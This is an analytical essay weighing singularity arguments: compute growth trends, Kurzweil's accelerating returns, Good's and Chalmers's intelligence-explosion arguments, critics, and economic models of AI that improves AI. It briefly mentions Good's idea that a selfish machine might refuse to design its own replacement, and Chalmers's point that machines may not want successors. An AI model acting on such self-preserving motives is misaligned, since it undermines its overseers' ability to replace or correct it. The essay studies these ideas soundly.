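In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling about every year. Ten years later he forecast a doubling every two years instead. This trend, known as Moore's law, is a record of what one industry achieved and not a law of physics. It concerns the number of components on a chip rather than speed or price.

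Kurzweil prefers to chart how much computation a dollar buys, because that record starts decades before the first chip. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that this amount had grown a trillionfold in a century, and that the world wars and the Great Depression had no visible effect on the curve. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so each doubling took two and a half years on average. But he said that a doubling now took less than a year, and he expected another billionfold gain over the next 25 years.

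AI chips have improved much more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of figures from a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Over 25 years, that rate would bring a gain of about 21,000 times, far less than a billion. Three years is a short period to measure, but the rate is similar over a longer one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a chip that began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 of 2016, which also works out to 49% a year. Doubling every year would have made it 512 times as cost-effective.

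To calculate the 49%, Epoch AI adds up the performance of the AI chips that companies bought each quarter and divides by their inflation-adjusted price. Performance means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't increase it. Performance per dollar grew unevenly, rising only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. In mid-2024, a forecaster extrapolating from that period alone would have expected the next doubling to take twelve years.

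Kurzweil also predicted in 2009 that by 2019, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he estimated was enough to simulate a human brain. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips at average prices bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second on eight-bit numbers, less than a fiftieth of his figure for 2019. He was right that the growth would continue, but it has been much slower than he predicted.

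### How much of the growth is spending

Training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, is the figure AI companies care about most. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. In Epoch AI's longer series, training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010.

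Cheaper computation explains only part of the growth in training compute. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year and training compute grows fivefold, then spending has to grow by 5/1.49, or about 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Because the two factors multiply, it is fair to compare their contributions using logarithms, which attribute about a quarter of the growth to cheaper computation and three quarters to spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that costs rose more slowly over a longer period, by 2.4 times a year since 2016.

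Epoch AI has also divided the growth by cause. Each year, chips became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the total growth. The other two causes cost money, because developers must pay for more chips and for using them longer.

This matters for extrapolation because engineers may go on improving chips for decades, but spending can't outgrow the economy for long. If a training run costs $1 billion today and that cost multiplies by 3.5 each year, it would reach about $525 billion in five years and exceed the annual output of the United States in the ninth year. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at 49% a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would take nearly six years, compared with 17 months at the present rate.

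The growth of AI computing already shows some signs of strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money. The leading AI laboratories have so far taken a growing share of the world's computing power, so theirs has increased faster than the total. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue once they have most of it. It adds that producing chips much faster would require dramatic economic changes, since the industry's capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant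 and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training runs can't keep getting longer either. A developer who starts a very long run commits to today's chips and methods, and a rival who waits a few months can start with better ones and finish first. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027, or possibly as late as 2029. If the only remaining sources of growth were faster chips and more of them, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.4 each year.

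None of this proves that a slowdown is coming, because companies could buy more chips, and investors may keep paying if the products earn enough. Progress in AI also doesn't depend on hardware alone. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms are worth another factor of three a year, with a range of two to six. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, and software may be part of the reason. But extending the fivefold line to 2035 means forecasting what investors will do as well as how engineering will progress, and a century of data on the price of computation doesn't help predict what investors will do.

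### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" covers biology and technology in general, not just the falling price of computers. He argued at length in a 2001 essay that any evolutionary process uses what it has already produced to create the next stage, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a talk that the Long Now Foundation summarised, he says that progress doubles its pace about every ten years. At that rate, the next hundred years would bring about 15,000 years' worth of progress at today's pace. It is hard to know what would count as evidence against this, because progress has no unit.

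The law is easier to test in computing. Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually hits a limit, but says another then takes over. In his account, electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes every year until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors were available. In 2009 he expected flat chips to stop shrinking around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to replace them. AI companies still use silicon chips, so molecular computing hasn't arrived on his schedule, but performance per dollar has kept rising.

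Four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next are decent evidence that a fifth is possible. But Kurzweil chose computing because its curve had kept going. Airliners, by contrast, became much faster between the 1920s and the 1960s, but today's are no faster than the jets of the 1960s. If someone picks the technology with the longest run of growth out of a hundred, that run is weaker evidence of a general law than if they had picked the technology beforehand.

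### The milestone chart

The best-known illustration of the law is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), which Kurzweil used to show that evolution and technology form one accelerating process. It plots major events from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present.

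The blogger Kevin Drum agreed with most of the book but noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before publication. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now arrive about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a line on a log-log plot, and that the chart only showed that change had accelerated in the past.

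Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, thought there was a more basic problem than the missing thirty years. He argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a chart like this points to a singularity "now" whenever anyone draws it. An invented list of events shows how this can happen. The list has two dates from each tenfold span of the past, chosen without any theory about what happened on them (8,000, 3,000, 500, 200, 30 and 12 years ago), and one last event 2 years ago.

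| Years before the present | Years until the next event | Second column divided by the first |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 3,000 | 2,500 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 300 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 170 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.83 |

The time from each event to the next is always between 60% and 85% of the time from that event to the present. Such small differences hardly show on a log-log chart that covers several powers of ten, so the points form a nearly straight line. The line has to end on the day the chart is drawn, because the next event can't be later than that day. Someone using the same method in 1500 would have picked other dates and got the same line, ending in 1500. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in his own time and concluding that the singularity was imminent.

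Kelly goes too far when he writes that any log-log graph will do this. A list with one event every hundred years gives a flat line. If the waits halved every fixed number of years, as in exponential acceleration, the points would form a curve. A straight line like the one in the table means that the frequency of events is proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the day somebody drew the chart. Unlike an exponential, this function has a mathematical singularity, which falls at T. So the chart shows that the listed events are much more crowded in recent times, but not that their frequency grew exponentially. The crowding is surely due in part to history speeding up and in part to people remembering the recent past in more detail, but we can't separate the two effects using the chart.

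Other critics, among them the biologist PZ Myers, complained that Kurzweil had picked the events by hand. Kurzweil answered with a second chart, which used 15 lists compiled by other people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. Their events fell along much the same line. This is a good answer to that complaint, but it doesn't address Kelly's objection. The people who made the lists all lived in the same recent period and had the same reasons to divide recent history more finely, so they are far from independent in the sense Goldman uses in his argument about experts.

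Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, tried to test the exponential trend in milestones against later events. He wrote in 2021 that the trend implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, each as important as the transistor, nuclear energy, the discovery of DNA's structure or the internet, but he counted none.

If Modis counted correctly, this is strong evidence against the accelerating trend. Suppose milestones arrive at random, and the accelerating trend predicts five on average while steady progress predicts one. The chance of seeing none is 0.7% under the accelerating trend and 37% under steady progress, which favours steady progress by about 55 to 1. But another judge might count the smartphone, gene editing and deep learning. The chance of seeing exactly three is 14% under the accelerating trend and 6% under steady progress, so the same twenty years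 would favour acceleration by a little over 2 to 1. Modis also wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and people often recognise a milestone only decades later. The result depends on judgements such as whether gene editing is as important as the transistor, so the test can't settle much.

### Why an exponential has no knee

Exponential growth has no "knee of the curve", the point where Kurzweil's book says nearly flat growth shoots upward. Where the curve seems to take off depends on the choice of axes. If a quantity doubles every year, its graph over ten years seems to take off around year seven. On a graph over twenty years, year seven lies in the flat part and the take-off seems to come around year seventeen. Because 2^(t+10) = 1,024 × 2^t, the next ten years look exactly like the last ten with bigger numbers on the vertical axis.

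In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed with Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the Singularity is neither a point of infinite growth nor a discrete event. His better argument uses the example of the early internet. When the network grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which is the same curve on a logarithmic chart, and this growth changed daily life. Smooth growth can therefore have sudden effects when a quantity reaches a level that matters.

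A growth curve doesn't show how much growth a particular capability requires. Someone who knew only the number of connected computers could not have worked out that 10 million was enough to support online shopping. Similarly, a chart of computing power can be used to date the arrival of a machine that can do scientific research only if you know how much computing power such a machine needs. Kurzweil based his figure on estimates of the brain's computing power. He reports four methods that gave between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a range that would take more than eleven years to cover at 49% improvement a year. The brain also shows only that some system with that much computing power can think, which doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the software for it.

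### Why early data can't show the ceiling

Most growth in nature stops eventually. The simplest description is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the quantity, r is its growth rate when it is small, and K is the ceiling it approaches. Exponential growth has the same equation without the bracket. When N is 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99, so logistic growth is 1% slower than exponential growth. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% slower, and at half the ceiling it is half as fast.

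The table follows three quantities that start at 1 and would double every year if nothing held them back.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 91 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 99.7 |

After a year, you would need very accurate measurements to tell the columns apart, but by year 15 the largest figure is more than 300 times the smallest. Real data on computing are far too imprecise to detect a 1% difference in the growth rate. Epoch AI's confidence interval for the yearly gain in performance per dollar runs from 36% to 66%, so AI chips could be at 10% of a ceiling now and we couldn't tell from the data.

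The equation doesn't show that a ceiling is near, though critics sometimes use it that way, because the data fit a ceiling a million times higher equally well. Finding the ceiling requires studying what would cause it. Kurzweil did this for physical limits. He told Drum by email that he had examined how much computation matter and energy could support, including the problem of heat, and his book puts that limit far above what he thinks the Singularity requires. But a budget can set a much lower ceiling than physics does, and his analysis doesn't cover what happens when three quarters of the growth comes from spending.

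### Paul Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a reply to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that human-level AI also needs software, and that writing it would require a scientific understanding of how the mind works. In their view, such understanding doesn't grow exponentially, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, which slows progress. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They also objected that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law, and that trends of this kind can end.

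Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later. He responded to the last point by arguing that the laws of thermodynamics are also statistical. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule of a gas, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he argued that the work of many unpredictable inventors adds up to a smooth curve in the same way. The comparison is weak because a small container of gas holds more than a billion billion molecules, while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, and a war or a loss of investor confidence could affect all of them at once.

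His answer about software was stronger. He cited a standard planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-millionfold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000. This is one favourable example, but it shows that software can improve as fast as hardware, and Epoch AI's estimate that AI software improves threefold a year supports the same conclusion.

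Kurzweil also thought that Allen exaggerated the complexity of the brain. He had already argued to Kelly that the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, so the brain's design can't contain more information than that. This limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but cells have to carry them out. Knowing the length doesn't explain how cells turn the instructions into a brain, and even a short program can be very hard to find.

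Later events have contradicted Allen and Greaves on their central example. Developers trained large networks on huge amounts of text to build programs that write, translate and prove theorems, without a theory of how the mind works. Brain science may have slowed down as Allen and Greaves said, but AI could advance anyway. This supports Kurzweil's conclusion more than his reasoning, since he expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain. The general form of the complexity brake is still a serious objection, because AI research may itself get harder as it advances. Economists have built formal models of whether better machines could make up for that.

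### Which claims the curves support

The curves mainly support the first of the six component claims. Computing power has grown exponentially for over a century, and continued growth for some years is more likely than a sudden stop. The rate is less certain because most of the recent growth in training compute depends on spending.

Growth curves in computing give some support to the second claim, that machines can match people at most intellectual work, because models trained with more computing power have consistently performed better. But the evidence for that connection comes from testing the models. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index, and the best score has risen steadily, by 14 points a year, since late 2024. Nobody knows how many points separate today's systems from a machine that could replace a scientist. Trends in time horizon, the length of task an AI system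 can complete, are more directly relevant.

Charts of chip prices can't show whether machines can do AI research with little human help, or whether superintelligence would quickly transform the world. The curves have some bearing on the fourth and fifth claims, that AI speeds up its own progress and that the speed-up sustains itself. If either were true of hardware, the straight line on a logarithmic chart would bend upward, which it hasn't done yet. Performance per dollar has improved at about the same average rate since 2023 as since 2016, and growth in new computing capacity has slowed since 2023. This is only weak evidence against the two claims, because factories take years to build and AI could speed up work on algorithms long before it affected chips.

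## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known argument for the Singularity doesn't use growth curves at all. I. J. Good sketched it in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, which predicted an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. The version that everyone quotes is in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

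1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

A machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) closes this gap in the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. If people built the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a machine better than any that people can build, and therefore better than itself. If the second machine is a better designer than the first, the same reasoning leads to a third, and so on.

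This is a good argument for a rising sequence of machines, but it doesn't establish how large the steps would be. The sequence 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each step half the last, rises forever but never reaches 120. The argument doesn't rule out such a sequence, so it doesn't support Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers wanted to set the argument out so clearly that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to name the premise they denied. He uses three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

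1. People will create AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban or a lack of interest. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers never defined his terms. Pigliucci also took "absent defeaters" to mean that nothing gets in the way, which would make the conclusion nearly empty. The paper rules this reading out. If greater intelligence turns out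 to be impossible, or the improvements peter out, then a premise is false, but neither counts as a defeater.

Chalmers admits in a footnote that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. The distinction matters more now than it did in 2010, because many sceptics expect self-improvement to stall for lack of computing power to test new ideas, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains. If that shortage counts as a defeater, Chalmers could be right and there could still be no explosion.

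Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion. People may forbid the research, or the machines may not want successors. Good (1962) had already noted that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the second argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still see that evolution had produced it. Chalmers accepted that this raised real doubts and gave the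 argument a secondary role.

For the second premise, Chalmers argues that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Brain simulation may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. So the argument that best supports the first premise gives little direct support to the second, although Chalmers expects that simulated brains would help people find another method. The AI industry has since built its systems by machine learning instead, a method that developers have extended many times with more data and computing power. This makes the second premise look stronger than it did in 2010.

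### The proportionality assumption

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, it can design a machine 10% more intelligent than the best its maker could design. That machine can do the same, and after 49 generations intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one family of machines, and only for enough generations.

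His evidence for proportionality is thin. He points out that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person seems fairly small, but Turing helped design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to this example, and both seem right. First, the example comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that proportionality lasts. Second, it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

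In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper. By his count, about seven came from wholehearted sceptics, but he was disappointed that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the matter. One sceptic, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, came close when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each new generation as an improvement of at least a fixed size. It does, but the definition can't guarantee that the next generation will exist, and Chalmers agreed that a critic could still question whether it will.

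He also passed on a parody from a teacher at one of his talks. A superteacher is someone who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better probably can't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the human brain limits how far the process could go. Machine design may well be different, but because the argument has the same form in both cases, someone has to study machines to find out.

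### Infinitely many generations in four years

So far nothing in the argument makes the process fast. Chalmers takes the case for speed from Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher who published it in 1985, and from Yudkowsky, who put it more briefly in 1996. Suppose that it takes AI researchers two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years of work in one calendar year, and the generation after that takes six months. The total time is

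2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each term halves the remaining distance to four, so the sum never passes it. Ten generations are complete about a day and a half before the four years are up, and infinitely many more follow in the time that remains. After ten generations, the machines run 1,024 times as fast as at the start. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent, as in Chalmers's example, they are about 2.6 times as intelligent.

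Chalmers himself says that physics would prevent that last part. But the example fails well before it reaches physical limits, because the eleventh generation has to design, make and install its new processors in under 18 hours, and chip factories take months to make chips. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. He shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it stays fixed, growth can't do this, however large the improvement per generation.

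If no generation can take less than three months, the first four generations still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. The machines run 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, 512 times after five, and 8,192 times after six. This growth becomes exponential rather than reaching a mathematical singularity, but it would still be much faster than anything in the history of computing. Ord also describes growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, a quantity whose exponent doubles every year goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Showing that infinite growth is impossible therefore does little to show that progress would be slow.

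### When each gain is smaller than the last

The alternative to proportionality is diminishing returns. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. However long this continues, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

As in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the outcome depends on the ratio of each gain to the one before. If the first gain is g and the ratio r is below 1, the total gain is g/(1 − r). The table starts from a human level of 100 with a first gain of 10 points.

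| Each gain compared with the one before | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 90% | 165 | 200 | 200 |
| 99% | 196 | 734 | 1,100 |
| 100% | 200 | 1,100 | none |
| 110% | 259 | about 1.4 million | none |

The last row is the proportional case, in which each generation is 10% better than the one before. After ten generations, an observer would find it hard to tell the third row from the fourth, although only the third has a ceiling. In the third row, intelligence levels off, but at eleven times the human level. Diminishing returns therefore prevent unlimited growth, but they prevent superintelligence only if they are steep.

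A speed explosion can't raise any of these ceilings. If generations get shorter, as in the four-year example, the machines in the first row reach 120 sooner. But Chalmers points out that speed alone could have some of the same effects. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project did in five years, without needing to be any cleverer than they were.

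### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments for that doubt. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had made nearly the same six points a year before Walsh, and he later tried to answer both sets of arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017).

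Diminishing returns is one of the six. Walsh remarks that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, the system never gets beyond doubling its intelligence. This assumes a first gain of 50%, and with a first gain of 10% it never gets beyond 120, as in the table. Yampolskiy replies that some sums of shrinking terms have no limit. The best-known is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which eventually passes any number. He is right, but the sum grows very slowly. With a first gain of 10 points, a machine improving this way would need 12,367 generations to double its intelligence. It would take something like the four-year speed-up to turn that into an explosion. His better reply is that smarter machines may also find better improvements.

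Walsh considers his point about "meta-intelligence" one of the strongest of his six arguments. Being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but a program that recognises speech can't improve deep learning. People had made every advance in the method themselves. Yampolskiy grants that this is probably the best of the six, but replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research too. That doesn't help much, because the argument for an intelligence explosion is supposed to explain how superintelligence comes about. Walsh's evidence is dated, though. Ord lists later cases in which AI systems found a faster way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code for new AI systems, and ran experiments to improve them. People helped in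 these cases, but the gap between doing tasks and improving AI is narrower than Walsh's example suggests.

Walsh says speed doesn't add intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn, but this is pure speculation. A simpler answer is that the speed argument starts with machines that can already do research, and a faster researcher gets more research done.

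Walsh also sees no reason why human-level intelligence should be a tipping point. Yampolskiy responds with a principle from the theory of computation, that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any calculation a computer can. But a 1980s home computer with enough memory could do the same, and it can't design anything. Walsh is probably right about the human level, but he accepts that there may be a tipping point at another level, and Chalmers's argument would work just as well from there.

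In the last two arguments, Walsh points to physical limits, such as the speed of light, and to problems that no computer can solve, however powerful it is. Yampolskiy replies that the physical limits may be too far off to matter, and that superintelligence doesn't require solving every problem. These are good replies. People can't solve the unsolvable problems any more than mice can, yet people are far more intelligent than mice. Chalmers adds that it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence.

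### Thorstad and his critics

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim about growth. He cites the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and gives four other reasons for doubt: good ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of any process holds up the rest, physical resources run out, and intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

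Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. Critics have answered that progress can still accelerate if the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of intelligence takes a year, each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and each doubling lets the machines do twice as much work per year. The second doubling then takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each doubling takes three times as much work instead, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Thorstad doesn't claim that harder ideas are decisive on their own, and he mentions that several models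 of an explosion already include them. But the example shows that the outcome depends on how fast the work grows compared with how fast the machines' output grows, and neither side can find those rates by reasoning alone.

His point about slow parts has a similar answer. If machines could do nine-tenths of a job instantly but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole job would get only ten times faster. That rules out unlimited acceleration. But AI research at ten times its present speed would complete ten years of work in one, which many people would consider an explosion.

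Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. For chess and Go, that finding depends on the rating scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Walsh notes more generally that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if measured on a logarithmic scale. Until someone settles on a unit, "intelligence grows exponentially" and "intelligence grows linearly" could describe the same machines. This is a problem for Thorstad's argument, but a worse one for people who predict exponential growth in intelligence, since their claim depends on having a unit.

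Thorstad is most convincing when he examines Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. He gets this result only by assuming that improvement becomes easier as the system gets more intelligent. He supports the assumption by supposing that computer capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose enormously, and that computers with 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972 aren't 33 million times as intelligent. So the history Bostrom relies on suggests that improvement was getting harder.

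Some of Thorstad's critics also reject his starting point. They argue that economic growth has sped up over the long run of human history, so further acceleration wouldn't be extraordinary. That may be a reason to start with a higher probability for fast economic growth, but it is less clearly a reason to expect machines hundreds of times more intelligent than people, the claim Thorstad set out to criticise.

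### Whether intelligence is one thing

Kevin Kelly, who criticised Kurzweil's milestone chart, raised a more basic objection in his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Minds combine many kinds of thinking, and the mixture differs between species. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. In his view, machines can develop in many different directions, but there is no single scale of intelligence for them to move up.

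Seven years earlier, Chalmers had given a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence, so Kelly's objection doesn't apply to it. This version needs one ability, such as skill at programming, that helps a system make successors with more of that ability. It also needs a second ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises when the first rises far enough. Under these conditions, absent defeaters, both abilities explode. But anyone who uses this version has to show that the two abilities are connected. Programs might become ever better at programming without getting better at diplomacy or medicine. Chalmers finds the connection more plausible for science than for happiness.

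The AI researcher François Chollet made a related objection in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", also from 2017. He argued that people's ability to solve problems depends not only on their brains but also on their bodies, their upbringing, and the tools and knowledge of their civilisation. A child who grew up outside human society would have a normal brain but could do very little with it. A much better brain in the same surroundings would therefore soon be limited by them. Chollet added that science already improves its own tools, yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing effort.

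Yudkowsky replied that human minds are general enough to succeed in environments very unlike the one they evolved in, citing the fact that people have walked on the Moon. Surroundings clearly matter, but they can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees that psychologists raised in their own homes didn't learn to talk. Scientists have also had much the same brains throughout the history of science, so its steady pace can't show what would happen if the researchers' minds improved as well.

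In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers answered an earlier version of the same objection by saying that developers could give an AI a body and a culture. Today's language models have taken in a large part of human culture from written text, so they don't start where the isolated child does. Chollet's objection is stronger for knowledge that nobody has yet. To get that knowledge, a machine has to run experiments, and many of them can't be sped up.

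### What an argument of this kind can establish

Good and Chalmers give decent reasons to think that superintelligence is possible, and that machines could play the main part in creating it. None of the objections shows otherwise, and Walsh even expected machines to surpass people. The argument also establishes that if the proportionality thesis holds for some kind of machine that people can build, only a defeater would prevent superintelligence. This is the missing connection between the third of the six component claims, that machines can do AI research, and the fifth, that the speed-up sustains itself. The connection depends entirely on the proportionality thesis, for which Chalmers offers a single example and, by his own account, no knockdown argument.

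Premises like these can't establish rates or dates. Chalmers chose "within centuries" and "within decades" because they seemed cautious, and he didn't derive them from anything. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, which is about 25 years if a generation takes six months and nearly five centuries if it takes ten years. Both are consistent with the proportionality thesis, which doesn't involve time, although only the first fits his "within decades". Anyone who uses the argument to support a date such as 2030 or 2045 has taken the date from somewhere else and needs separate evidence for it.

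Chalmers concluded only that people should take the hypothesis very seriously, by which he mainly meant that they should investigate it. He wrote in 2012 that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would be enough reason for at least a hundred people to think hard about it. His argument is easily strong enough to justify this modest request.

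## Economic models of AI that improves AI

Chalmers's argument requires each improvement in machine intelligence to lead to another of at least the same proportion, and he had little evidence that it would. Economists have a way to quantify this. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of growth in which research can get harder as knowledge accumulates, so an economy needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI software, with AI systems doing part of the research that improves the software.

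### The number that decides the outcome

Let A be the level of AI software. If A doubles, developers can train an equally good model with half as much computing. In the model, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^φ · R^λ

R is research effort, which you can think of for now as the number of researchers. The exponent λ depends on how well they work side by side. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in the same time. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ depends on how past progress affects further progress, and its role is clearer if you divide both sides by A to get the percentage growth rate:

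growth rate of A = R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

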